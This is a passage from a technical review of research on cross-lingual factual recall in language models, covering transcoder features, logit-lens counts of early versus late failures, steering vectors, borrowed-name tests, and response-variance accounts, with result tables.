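Harrasse and colleagues looked for the components behind late conversion with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a second network that learns to imitate the MLP blocks of a model, using features like those that Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only a few of them are active at once. The transcoder first calculates how active each feature is from the input h to the MLP block at a layer:

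feature activations = ReLU(encoder matrix × h + constant)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A feature at layer 3 can then contribute to the imitated MLP output at layer 3 and at every later layer, which is why the transcoder is called "cross-layer":

imitated output at layer k = sum of the contributions of features from layers up to k + constant

Researchers can use this to trace which features influence one another and, ultimately, the next word. The transcoder's imitation is imperfect and does not include attention.

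To see how the training data matter, Harrasse and colleagues trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the data, and the other languages shared the rest equally. The larger of these models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. For each feature, they measured how evenly it was active across the languages:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅)

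Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the feature's activity in the five languages. H is zero for a feature active in only one language and highest for one equally active in all five. In the 12-layer models, average H was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, even when 90% of the training data was English. The same pattern was the evidence for a shared space in the model trained on no English. The four-layer models did not show this pattern, perhaps because they were too small.

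In the late layers, a few features were active on 50% to 100% of all tokens in a single language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off these features for one language and added those for another, the correct word in the new language rose substantially in the ranking. To make that word the model's answer, they usually had to change other features too or adjust the strength of the intervention. The late features therefore help select the output language, but not alone.

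Features that distinguish languages may also be harder to control in larger models. In Gemma 3 4B, Qian and Scherrer found features at layers 24 and 25 that clearly distinguished Swedish from Norwegian, but changing them at the last token did not change the output language. Attention probably matters as well. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen 2.5 7B working on a German mathematics problem with 25 "retrieval-transition" heads switched off. The model judged the two statements in the problem correctly but then repeated itself and never gave an answer. This is only one example, and switching off so many heads could disrupt more than the choice of words.

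Harrasse and colleagues traced failures in their own models and found problems well before the last layers. For an Arabic prompt about the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90% English lacked a group of middle-layer features related to men and women. Adding this group led the model to the right answer. For another prompt, about what football, cycling and baseball have in common, the relevant features were too weak in Arabic, and strengthening them also led to the right answer.

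Part of the cause was how the tokenizer split words. Although it was trained on equal amounts of each language, it split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English, and most of the Arabic tokens had no meaning of their own. The more tokens a word had, the weaker the link from those tokens to the features needed for the answer.

Harrasse and colleagues also found weak features in the late layers. Further training on Arabic, Chinese or German changed the late features most, which they interpret as repairing the output stage. But further training can improve the output by changing the last layers even if the original fault lies in earlier layers. Their prompts also test opposites and categories rather than facts. Still, if a Llama model has similar faults, bypassing its last two layers would not correct them.

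### Later evidence on where errors begin

A more direct way to test the last layers is to leave them unchanged and improve the middle ones. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) did this with versions of Qwen3 8B that specialise in reasoning in different languages, replacing some middle layers of the French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili versions with those of the English version. The swap closed most of the gap with reasoning in English, and the models still reasoned in their own language almost all the time. On a difficult mathematics test, a gap of about 9 points remained for Swahili and about 3 for the other four languages. If the last layers were the main obstacle, the swap should have helped much less. However, the tests measured reasoning, where a model writes a long text before answering, and recalling a fact may depend more on the last layers.

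*The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that a correction in the last layers can restore the output language without restoring the content. The experiment pushed an image-describing model towards English in the middle layers, then applied the opposite push in layers 29 to 39. All the Korean and Vietnamese outputs returned to the right language, as did 70% of the Japanese ones. But a score for content in the target language fell from 0.54 to 0.10 for Japanese, and fell similarly for the other two languages. The second push also made 54% of the Vietnamese outputs degenerate, so it probably caused some of the damage.

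*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) uses KLAR to examine OLMo-2 7B, a model trained mainly on English. In one Spanish example, the model retrieves "London" but fails to produce "Londres". This is a clearer case of failed conversion than the Toronto example, because the place is right and only the language is wrong. Yet the most common failure in all languages was an incoherent answer, such as a random number, the word "what" or a mixture of languages. Among the remaining errors, the model typically gave the right answer in English when tested in Russian or in languages written in the Latin script. In languages with other scripts, it more often gave a wrong fact in the right language, which von Rad and colleagues attribute partly to weaker retrieval. They don't report how many errors were of each type.

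They also trained the model with rewards for correct answers in the language of the question. Average accuracy in the seven KLAR languages included in this training rose from 24.6% to 33.0%, mostly because the model gave fewer incoherent answers. The training did little to stop the model from giving the right answer in English instead of the language of the question, because it created nearly as many new cases of this as it removed.

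Some of the researchers behind KLAR have moved towards an explanation that places the failure earlier in the model's processing. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* tested 12 newer models on the dataset and also had them translate the names of the subjects and answers. Consistency between two languages was almost never higher than the model's accuracy in translating the answers, which fits the idea that a model has to be able to express the answer in both. But consistency correlated more strongly with accuracy in translating the subjects (above 0.7 in every model) than the answers (above 0.5). These correlations may partly reflect general ability in a language, but they suggest that the failure often starts with the name in the question.

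## Does the question fail to reach the fact in the first place?

Late conversion can only corrupt an answer the model has already found. If a Japanese question never triggers recall, the right answer doesn't form in any language, and fixing the last layers won't help. Lu and colleagues counted both kinds of failure in Llama 3.2 3B and concluded that most errors begin before the output stage.

Their dataset has 477 facts, each in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the facts and prompts, and the researchers checked them by hand. The facts cover ten relations, including a country's currency, an animal's biological class, the original language of a book and the instrument a musician plays. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "The primary instrument played by Joe Hisaishi is the".

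### Counting early and late failures

There are 2,385 prompts in the five languages other than English. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues recorded whether the final answer was right and whether the logit lens ranked the right English answer first at layer 21 of 28. The table shows their results as counts per 1,000 prompts.

| | Right English answer at layer 21 | No right English answer at layer 21 |
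|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 161 | 52 |
| Final answer wrong | 171 | 616 |

The model answers 213 prompts correctly. It fails on 171 prompts even though the correct English answer appears at layer 21, which looks like a failure to convert that answer into the target language in the later layers. It fails on another 616 with no correct English answer at that layer, and Lu and colleagues attribute these errors to recall. By this count, 78% of the errors start early. The counts cover all five languages, but the layer-by-layer curves published with them are for Japanese only.

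However, a missing English answer doesn't prove that recall failed. For about a quarter of the correct answers (52 of 213), the right English answer didn't rank first at layer 21 either. The model may have reached these answers without an English step, or the English word may have ranked first at another layer. In some of the 616 failures, the model may likewise have recalled the right fact in a form that the lens didn't show.

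The split also depends heavily on the layer. At layer 20, only 12% of the errors come with a right English answer. The share is 22% at layer 21 and stays between 23% and 25% from layer 22 to layer 25. At layer 26 it jumps to 51%, which would make late conversion the more common problem. The scoring may explain part of this jump, because it counts a token as right if it is any part of the English answer. The single letter "B" would count for "Buddhism", and a model about to write the French "Bouddhisme" might well produce that letter too.

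Another problem is that Lu and colleagues kept facts that the model gets wrong in English, and these failures are not part of the cross-lingual gap. English accuracy on their test set was 61.3%, so about 387 of every 1,000 prompts test a fact that the model gets wrong in English too. If all 387 were among the 616 early failures, 229 early failures would remain, against 171 late ones, and late conversion would account for 43% of the errors instead of 22%. With the counts from layer 26, the same assumption would leave almost no early failures.

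### Signs of weak recall

The model's intermediate layers also provide evidence for early failure. When the lens decodes layer 16, a word for the relation, such as "religion", ranks first in 32.65% of prompts in the other languages, compared with 43.30% in English. The relation appears at about the same depth as in English, but less often. This measure is biased towards English because it counts only English words for the relation, so the Japanese word for religion, for example, would not count. Even if the bias accounts for none of the 11-point gap, the gap seems too small to explain why accuracy falls from 61% in English to 20% in the other languages.

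A test of attention heads gives stronger evidence. For each relation, such as the language of a book or the class of an animal, Lu and colleagues used activation patching to find the five heads that contribute most to correct answers in English. These heads differ between relations. They then switched off the heads while the model worked on prompts in other languages. This did considerable damage on prompts the model had answered correctly, but made almost no difference on those where it had been wrong and the lens showed no correct English answer.

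The model uses some of the same heads to recall a fact in Japanese as in English, and in many failures these heads contribute nothing. A fault confined to the last layers would not easily explain this. But the finding doesn't show why the heads stay inactive. The model may not have recognised the subject's name, the relation may not have reached the last token, or the model may not have treated the sentence as a request for a fact.

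The model may simply have been continuing the prompt as a question, a possibility that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The Chinese prompt for "The main religion in Thailand is" ends with 是 ("is"), and adding 什么 ("what") turns it into a question. Japanese and Korean also put the question word where the answer would go. In English, French and Spanish, the question word normally comes first, so an unfinished statement is more likely to continue with a fact. The accuracies fit this explanation: 2.4% in Chinese, 6.5% in Japanese and 10.5% in Korean, but 36.2% in Spanish and 46.4% in French. Lu and colleagues also mention that the top word in the lens was often nonsensical, and their example is "WHAT".

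### A vector for translation

Llama 3.2 3B can translate many of the answers it fails to give. With prompts such as "Please translate this word into Spanish. Word: mammal, Translation:", it produced the right word 56.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for the factual prompts. Both tasks depend mainly on the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 27, but the neurons there respond differently in each task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.5.

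Lu and colleagues therefore tried to push the model towards the way it works when translating. At a chosen layer, they calculated:

translation vector = average state for translation prompts − average state for factual prompts

Both averages are for the last token and cover all the languages and relations. The researchers added the vector to the last token's state at layer 21 while the model answered factual prompts. Among prompts where the intermediate English answer was correct, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.56% to 67.74%.

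These figures are averages across the five languages, and Chinese alone accounts for nearly half of the gain because its rate rose from 0% to 67%. When all prompts count equally, the starting point is 49.45% and the gain is about 18 points. Words that are the same in English and the target language explain little of the gain, which was still 16.7 points without them.

A rate of exactly zero in Chinese is suspicious in a model that can translate. If the model was continuing the sentence with "what", the vector may have helped by signalling that a noun should come next, as one would after "Translation:". The vector's other effects also suggest that it does more than repair conversion. In Japanese, for example, it raised the share of prompts with a correct English answer at layer 21 from 12% to 24%.

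### A vector for recall

The recall vector addresses the earlier failures. Lu and colleagues gave the model prompts with five solved examples of the same relation, such as "Q: Kazakhstan A: Islam", followed by a new question. They averaged the state at the last token over all relations and languages in their training set, doubled this average, and added it at layer 3 to prompts without examples. The vector can't supply particular facts, because it is the same for every prompt.

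| Accuracy (%) | Original | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

Lu and colleagues report a joint gain of 19.04 points on average and up to 37.6 points in the weakest language. From the table, the average gain works out slightly higher, at about 21 points for the five languages other than English. These are large improvements for two fixed vectors, and they show that the model could recall many more facts than it did without them.

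These results are weaker evidence that there are two separate faults. When used separately, the translation vector raised accuracy outside English by 11 points and the recall vector by 19. If each vector repaired a different fault, using both should have raised it by about 30 points or more. But adding the translation vector to the recall vector gained less than 2 points over the recall vector alone, so the two seem to correct mostly the same errors. The recall vector also raised the rate of correct conversion in Chinese from 0% to 59%, although it was meant to help an earlier stage.

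The recall vector also raised English accuracy by 11 points, which suggests that the prompt often didn't make the task clear enough for the model, even in English. Putting five examples in the prompt worked even better. Lu and colleagues expected this because examples give more specific information about the task and the language. But examples about Kazakhstan and Mexico don't contain the main religion of Thailand. If adding them produces the right answer, the model already stored the fact and could retrieve it when asked in that language.

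*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* reports that the same model, Llama 3.2 3B, averages 65% across 17 languages on the KLAR questions when each prompt includes three examples. The facts and scoring are different, so the comparison is rough, but many of the 616 early failures probably reflect confusion about the task rather than an inability to find the fact.

But confusion over unfinished sentences can't be the whole explanation, because the two vectors also improved accuracy in 11 of 12 languages on KLAR, where each prompt contains a full question. Accuracy rose by 36.5 points in Japanese and 29.5 in Chinese. The vectors also helped Qwen 2.5 3B in most languages.

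Lu and colleagues also compared the vectors with two better-known methods. Fine-tuning the model gave higher accuracy overall. Having the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back gave lower accuracy, because errors built up at each step. In one case, the model translated a Chinese question about the original language of the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* as a question about the cathedral, and then answered "Latin".

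### Why two studies blame different stages

Wang and colleagues found the main failure in late conversion, while Lu and colleagues found far more failures in recall. Both studies used the logit lens on Llama models but differed in almost everything else.

The choice of cases probably matters most. Wang and colleagues examined only facts the model gets right in English, which excludes facts it can't recall in any language. Lu and colleagues examined every wrong answer. By the calculation above, this difference alone could nearly double the share of errors that come from late conversion.

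The prompts differ as well. KLAR's prompts end with "The answer is:", which makes it clear that an answer should follow. An unfinished sentence makes the task easier to misunderstand, and the lens would show the resulting errors as failures of recall.

This may be one reason why Llama 2 7B averaged 71% on KLAR, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 21% outside English on a different test. Most of the KLAR facts are also well known. The few errors of a model that gets most questions right may well differ in kind from the errors of a model that gets most questions wrong.

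The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues counted individual prompts at one layer, and the result changes with the layer. Wang and colleagues averaged the rank of the right answer over all failures, which can't show how many of those failures contained the right answer. Neither study shows what share of ordinary cross-lingual errors begins at each stage.

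Copying a model's internal state from one language to another could settle the question. Researchers would test one model with both kinds of prompt, using only facts it reliably gets right in English. Suppose it names Canada's capital correctly in Spanish but answers "Toronto" in Chinese. They could copy the last token's state from the Spanish run into the Chinese run, at a layer after the answer has formed but before the model starts converting it into the output language. If the model then answers 渥太华 (Ottawa), its last layers work and the original error came earlier. If it still answers 多伦多 (Toronto), the error comes from the last layers.

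The copied state would also carry a signal to answer in Spanish. The researchers would have to replace that signal with one for Chinese, perhaps by adding the average difference between Chinese and Spanish states. Copying the state for "Canada" instead would show whether the problem lies in recognising the name.

Qian and Scherrer have run the closest experiment to this test. In their reading-comprehension swaps, the later layers could usually use a good state from another language. But the answers were single letters, which don't need to be converted into another language.

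### When the name is the obstacle

A question about Thailand contains common words such as "religion", which a model has seen many times in every major language. Names are often much rarer and can look completely different in another script. If a model doesn't connect the Japanese form of a name with what it learned from English text, it has nothing to extract the answer from.

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* reports correlations between translation accuracy and consistency, and also tests the link on individual facts. For each fact and pair of languages, it checks whether the model can translate the subject or the answer in either direction. When a model fails all four translations, it gets the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time, so being able to translate at least one of the names seems close to necessary for recalling the fact in both.

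It is far from sufficient. Llama 3.2 3B passes this lenient test in 98% of cases but answers correctly in both languages in only 53%. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures are nearly 100% and 64%. Some of the difference comes from facts that the models haven't learned in any language, but most failures involve at least one name that the model can translate when asked. Llama 3.2 3B also correctly translated many answer words that it failed to produce in response to a factual prompt.

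The paper gets more direct evidence by adding the subject's English name to the question. For example, a Japanese question about the capital of France contains "フランス (France)" but is otherwise in Japanese. Accuracy rises from 65% to 72% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 73% to 76% for Gemma 3 12B. For OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mainly on English, it rises from 43% to 56%. The gains are largest for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Replacing the name with its English form also helps, but slightly less.

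These gains amount to about a tenth to a quarter of each model's errors. The true share of cross-lingual errors that start with the name could be higher, since the total includes facts that the model can't recall in English either. But an English name may do more than identify the subject. It could also push the model towards the English-leaning part of the shared concept space, much as a steering vector does.

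Piratla and colleagues ran a similar test on stronger models and harder facts. They kept each ECLeKTic question in the target language but wrote its names as they appear in the source language. A Hebrew question about Kreeda Bharti, for example, would contain the organisation's name in Hindi. With Google's Gemini 2.0 models, this recovered 60% to 70% of the drop in accuracy between source and target language. The remaining drop was not statistically significant.

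This is some of the best evidence that the question often fails to reach the fact. Only the names changed, and the model still had to understand the rest of the question and answer it in the target language. The words that express the relation therefore seem to cause these models little trouble, unlike in Lu and colleagues' account of Llama 3.2 3B.

A borrowed name also indicates which language the fact comes from, which may explain part of the effect. Goldman and colleagues found that naming the source language in the prompt improved transfer, and that adding the title of the Wikipedia article improved it further, so the name seems to help beyond identifying the language.

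The failure does not seem to be explained by the model never having seen the name in the target language. Piratla and colleagues checked whether each name appears on the web in six languages with different scripts. The number of languages in which they found a name was hardly related to the number in which the model answered correctly. For example, when asked which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, a place in India, the model answered correctly in almost every language, although they found the name only in Hindi, English and Korean.

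Models can evidently recognise some names from their sound or from parts of their spelling. It is unclear why they recognise Pavagadh but fail on other names. A name in an unfamiliar form may still lead to the right fact, but more weakly. That would fit Piratla and colleagues' view that models are mainly less certain in the target language.

### Separate spaces for separate languages

Another account places the problem in the middle layers. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, argue that models give inconsistent answers when they work in a separate subspace for each language instead of the shared concept space. Each subspace is a set of directions that the model uses mainly for one language. Knowledge learned in English would then be harder to reach from a question in Swahili.

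They tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions, using a reading test in 122 languages, a knowledge test in 15 and a commonsense test in 10. At every fourth layer, they applied the logit lens to the full text of the answer options and calculated:

log ratio = log (probability of the options in the question's language ÷ probability of the same options in English)

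The ratio is above zero when the state is closer to the language of the question and below zero when it is closer to English. In the smaller models, it fell below zero in the middle layers and rose again near the end. The larger models stayed closer to the language of the question. In Gemma 2 27B, the ratio was above zero from layer 22 onwards. A comparison of internal states that doesn't rely on the vocabulary gave a similar result. States for different languages largely overlapped in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B but formed tighter, separate groups in the 27B model.

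When Lim and colleagues compared languages, they found that, in general, the further a model stayed from English in a given language, the less accurate it was in that language and the less knowledge it transferred from others. On the commonsense test, the correlation between the log ratio and accuracy was about −0.9 in all three Qwen models, but this was across only ten languages. On the reading test, which covers far more languages, the correlation between the log ratio and consistency was −0.4 in the smallest Qwen model, −0.2 in the middle one and zero in the largest.

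So the account works worst for the large models, which use separate subspaces most. They are also more accurate than the small ones, which would be surprising if separate subspaces were the main cause of errors. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge in each language independently. This could explain why Goldman and colleagues found that transfer levelled off in the larger Qwen 2.5 models.

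The log ratio may be misleading. The prompts list the answer options in the language of the question but not in English, so a model that copies well from its prompt would appear to favour that language. Tokenization could have a similar effect. When a language splits words into many pieces, the later pieces are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, which would raise the average probability of the options in that language.

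Steering tests whether these correlations are causal. Using 50 questions in each language, Lim and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's states for the English version and its states for the other version. They then added this difference to the last token's state in the middle layers. This made Gemma 2 2B more accurate and its answers more consistent with those it gave in English, while steering in the opposite direction made it worse. The gains were smaller in larger models. In Qwen 2.5 32B, steering could make answers more consistent with English but less accurate.

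Scores improved less on the knowledge test than on the reading test, where the passage already contains the information. Moving a small model towards English seems to help it understand and process a question, but it is much less clear whether this also lets the model reach facts it otherwise couldn't.

### Questions that need two facts

A question can also reach the wrong fact. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that require several steps, such as "the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris is". When asked in English, Qwen 2.5 7B links the American actor to the United States and answers "Washington". When asked in Italian, it links her to Canada and answers "Toronto", which is not Canada's capital.

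To find the components responsible, they used attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. Instead of copying each neuron's activation separately and running the model again, it estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = slope × (activation in the correct run − activation in the incorrect run)

The slope measures how much a small change in the neuron would affect the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. Sun and colleagues used the same method to work backwards from each important component and find what influences it.

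Many of the important neurons were the same across languages. One responded to "United States" and another to "Washington" in several languages. English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic also shared 7 of their 10 most important attention heads. In the Anna Faris example, the same head drew on neurons for America in the English run and on neurons for Canada in the Italian run. When the researchers strengthened the neurons for America and suppressed those for Canada, the model answered "Washington" in Italian.

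Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge but fails to access it in some languages, but their intervention supports only part of this. It shows that the model can use the shared neurons for the United States when answering the Italian question, and can get from there to Washington. But the researchers supplied the country themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could link Anna Faris to the United States in Italian.

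They also trained only the 40 most important heads, at most about 2% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 Japanese questions. Average accuracy across eight languages rose from 15.34% to 18.64%. Japanese improved most, from 9.99% to 20.28%, but every other language also improved, including English. Training the whole model raised Japanese accuracy slightly more but reduced English accuracy from 23.02% to 12.30%.

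Accuracy also improved in languages that were not part of the training, as we would expect if a shared mechanism was at fault. But the choice of heads mattered less than this explanation implies. When Sun and colleagues instead trained the 100 lowest-ranked heads, average accuracy still rose to 17.58%, a gain about two thirds as large as the one from training the top 40.

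## Is the fact out of reach, or is the model only less certain?

Studies of the cross-lingual gap often count one answer per question, which isn't enough to tell whether a model can't recall a fact or recalls it only some of the time. Suppose a model answers incorrectly when asked in Hebrew what year Kreeda Bharti was founded. If it gives the same wrong year every time, the correct year, 1992, seems to be out of its reach. If it gives 1992 in half of its attempts and various other years in the rest, it can recall the fact, but unreliably. Researchers disagree about which of these failures causes most of the gap.

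### The knowledge-barrier view

*Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, by Lynn Chua and colleagues, presents the main argument that the facts are out of reach. The six models it focuses on translated French, German, Spanish and Italian into English almost as well as Google Translate. Because the models evidently understood these languages, Chua and colleagues attribute the models' wrong answers to a barrier that stops them from using in one language what they learned in another.

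The main test uses MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. A model could answer a question translated entirely into French by using what it learned from French text alone, without any transfer between languages. To rule this out, Chua and colleagues translated the question and each option into randomly chosen languages, so a French question might have one German and one Italian option. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%.

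Some of this drop has little to do with knowledge. Accuracy was lowest when only the correct option was in another language, but when only one wrong option was in another language, accuracy was higher than when the whole question was in English. The models were apparently avoiding whichever option was in a different language from the rest.

In another test, models learned new facts in English, including details about 200 invented authors, and still scored best in English. The models can't have known about these authors before, so this is better evidence that the facts failed to transfer to other languages. But the score measured word overlap with an English answer, so a correct answer in French would have lost points.

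Chua and colleagues conclude that simple prompting can't remove the barrier. Asking models to translate each question into English first did not work well, partly because some models translated the question but never chose an option. However, giving GPT-4 five worked examples in the same mixture of languages raised its score to 77.7%, about 4 points below what it scored in English without examples. Much of the barrier, at least for GPT-4, seems to have been unfamiliarity with the format.

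### The same answer with a wider spread

Piratla and colleagues argue that a model usually favours the same answer in the source and target languages but is less certain of it in the target language. In their account, the model scores each possible answer. In the source language, it multiplies the scores by a number a, turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, and picks an answer at random with those probabilities.

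The number a controls how strongly the model favors answers with high scores. When the error is unbiased, the scores are the same in the target language, but a smaller number, b, replaces a. The ratio γ = b/a is the relative scale. When the error is biased, the scores are different in the target language, and a different answer may score highest.

With a relative scale of 0.5, the target probabilities are the square roots of the source probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that in Hindi the model gives 1992 a probability of 81%, two other years 9% each and a fourth year 1%. In Hebrew, these become about 56%, 19%, 19% and 6%. The model still favours 1992, but a single answer in Hebrew will be wrong about 44% of the time. Taking the most common of many Hebrew answers would almost always give the right year.

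Piratla and colleagues also prove a lower limit on confidence, the probability of the favourite answer, in the target language:

target confidence ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − c) ÷ c)^γ)

Here c is the confidence in the source language and m is the number of possible answers. With 10 possible answers, a relative scale of 0.5 and a source confidence of 0.9, the two factors are √9 = 3 and √(0.1/0.9) = 1/3. Their product is 1, so target confidence is at least 0.5. Raising source confidence to 0.99 raises this lower bound to about 0.77, so a small difference in source confidence can make a large difference in the target language.

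The limit describes the worst case, where all the wrong answers are equally likely. A source confidence of 0.9 would give a target confidence of 0.75 if a single wrong answer had the whole remaining 10%. The guarantee is weak for open questions. With 1,000 possible answers, the same source confidence guarantees a target confidence of only about 0.09. The proof also assumes that the error is unbiased, which only experiments can check.

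### Asking each question ten times

Piratla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model on ECLeKTic and on about 2,000 of the mixed-language MMLU questions. They collected ten responses to each question in each language and estimated that 90% to 95% of cases were unbiased.

For ECLeKTic, they turned each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. They averaged the embeddings in each language and measured the distance between the two averages. This distance fell as they included more responses, which they take as a sign that the answers in both languages have the same centre.

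But the distance would also fall if the centres were different. For n independent responses in each language:

average squared distance = (distance between the true centres)² + (source variance + target variance) ÷ n

Suppose the true centres of two languages are 1 unit apart and their variances add up to 9. The average squared distance is 10 with one response per language and 1.9 when ten are averaged, a drop of 81% even though the centres differ. The languages share a centre only if the distance approaches zero as more responses are averaged, so a drop alone doesn't show that they do.

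Even identical averages don't show that the answers agree. If a model outputs 1990 half of the time and 1994 the other half, its average is 1992, a year it never gives. Embeddings have a similar problem, because "Ottawa" and "Toronto" are both Canadian cities and probably have similar vectors. The method can therefore show that a model's answers are close to the right topic, but not that the right answer is its most likely one.

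Accuracy is better evidence. On the ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year, combining more responses made the models more accurate in the target language. With the most responses combined, the gap from the source language was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models tested. That is hard to explain if models usually tend to give a different year in the target language.

Piratla and colleagues also found that the majority answers in the two languages agreed more often when the model was more confident in the source language. At high confidence, the gap was close to zero. This fits their account, but it would also fit a barrier between languages, because when a fact appears often in the training data, the model is likely both to be more certain of it in the source language and to know it better in others.

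The estimate for MMLU depends on the rule for counting bias. A question counts as fully unbiased if the favourite answer is the same in both versions. Otherwise, it counts as biased only by the difference between the two versions in the probability of the original favourite. Suppose a model favours A over B by 60% to 40% in the original version, and B over A by 60% to 40% in the mixed version. This question adds only 0.2 to the bias count. If one question in five had a different favourite, with an average difference of 0.4, the estimate would still be 92% unbiased. The rule is reasonable, because ten responses can't reliably identify the favourite when two answers are close, but it makes bias look rarer than a simple count of changed favourites would.

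Some of the remaining bias comes from the questions. In one ECLeKTic item, the translation changed the festival name "Rock Basement" to "Rock Cellar", and the model's error went away when the researchers restored the name.

### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the most likely token at every step. This is the obvious remedy if the problem is only spread, but Piratla and colleagues found that it introduced bias. A likely reason is that the most likely token doesn't always lead to the most likely answer.

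Suppose a model writes years one digit at a time, and the correct year is 1992. In Hindi, it gives 1992 a probability of 80%, so at temperature zero it answers correctly. In Hebrew, it gives 1992 a probability of 40%, and 1985, 1986 and 1988 20% each. After "19", the digit 8 then has a probability of 60% and the digit 9 only 40%, so at temperature zero the model gives the same wrong year every time, even though 1992 is its most probable answer. Sampling several complete answers and taking the most common one avoids this problem.

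### What could cause the spread

Response variance describes a model's answers but doesn't explain why they vary. Piratla and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but suggest that answers might vary because the training data contains inconsistent facts across languages.

Weak recall could easily produce the same pattern. If a Hebrew question activates the right fact only half as strongly as a Hindi question does, and the competing answers weaken in proportion, the result is an unbiased error with a relative scale of 0.5. The borrowed-names test suggests weak recall, since putting the names in their source-language form removed most of the drop in accuracy. Late conversion could also add spread if the model sometimes chooses the wrong word for an answer it has found, but a conversion error that always turns Ottawa into Toronto would count as bias.

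The barrier and variance views overlap, because a partial barrier that weakens every answer equally would show up as variance. They differ only on whether the right answer remains the most likely one, and so on whether asking the question repeatedly in the target language can recover it.

### Adding translations to the question

Piratla and colleagues also tried to reduce the spread by adding up to five translations to each ECLeKTic question and asking for one answer. None of the translations used the script of the source language, so they couldn't reveal a name in its original spelling. For comparison, they had the models translate the question into English before answering in the question's original language.

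The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly in both the source and the target language, and how the gap in accuracy changed.

| Model | Original question | English translation first | Five translations added | Gap before and after adding five (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 41.9 | 45.3 | 10.9 → 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 54.7 | 55.6 | 8.8 → 3.2 |
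| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 27.9 | 32.5 | 3.8 → −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 | 6.0 → 3.4 |
| DeepSeek | 23.7 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 13.4 → 8.5 |

Using five translations helped all five models, while going through English helped only three. The gaps are uncertain by a few points, but the improvement also appeared on MultiLoKo, a benchmark of locally relevant questions with human translations.

The method worked less well for facts from languages with fewer Wikipedia pages. When questions from Hebrew or Indonesian pages were asked in those languages, five translations lowered GPT-5's score from 46.6% to 31.0% and GPT-5 mini's from 26.8% to 14.6%. These figures are not consistent with the main finding, although Piratla and colleagues say their results for different groups of languages are. ECLeKTic has only about 32 questions per source language, so the drop could partly be chance.

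The gains from adding translations don't show that variance is the cause, either. When a question about a Hindi fact is asked in Hebrew, an added English version would spell the subject's name in the Latin alphabet, which the model may recognise more easily. The translations could give the model another way to reach the fact, which would fit the barrier view.

Extra text can help even when it contains no information. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The model answered 26.2% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. It apparently used the extra tokens for more computation. This experiment changed the reasoning rather than the question, but it shows why a longer prompt should be compared with another of similar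 length.

### Searching through several languages

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated attempts in one language with attempts in many. In the multilingual attempts, the model translates the question into another language, answers it in that language and translates the answer back. The comparison uses ECLeKTic and part of CLIKE, a dataset of general facts that Wikipedia covers in all 13 of the dataset's languages. The table shows accuracy in percent.

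| Method | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 54.6 | 38.4 |
| Reason once in the question's language | 62.1 | 44.6 |
| Reason 13 times in the question's language and combine the answers | 61.2 | 50.6 |
| Reason once in English | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Reason once in a language the model chooses | 70.4 | 53.1 |
| Reason once in each language and combine the answers | 72.3 | 54.0 |
| Let the model choose a language 13 times and combine the answers | 75.0 | 59.3 |

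The CLIKE results are a serious problem for the view that variance explains most errors. If a model favours the right answer but gives it unreliably, a vote over 13 answers should improve accuracy, but it didn't when all 13 were in the question's own language. In Japanese, accuracy was 52.6% with one attempt, 53.3% with a vote over 13 Japanese attempts, and 72.1% with a vote over 13 languages. On many questions, the model must have favoured a wrong answer in Japanese and the right one in several other languages. Another way of combining attempts in the question's own language did slightly better, averaging 64.0% across CLIKE, but was still far below the multilingual vote.

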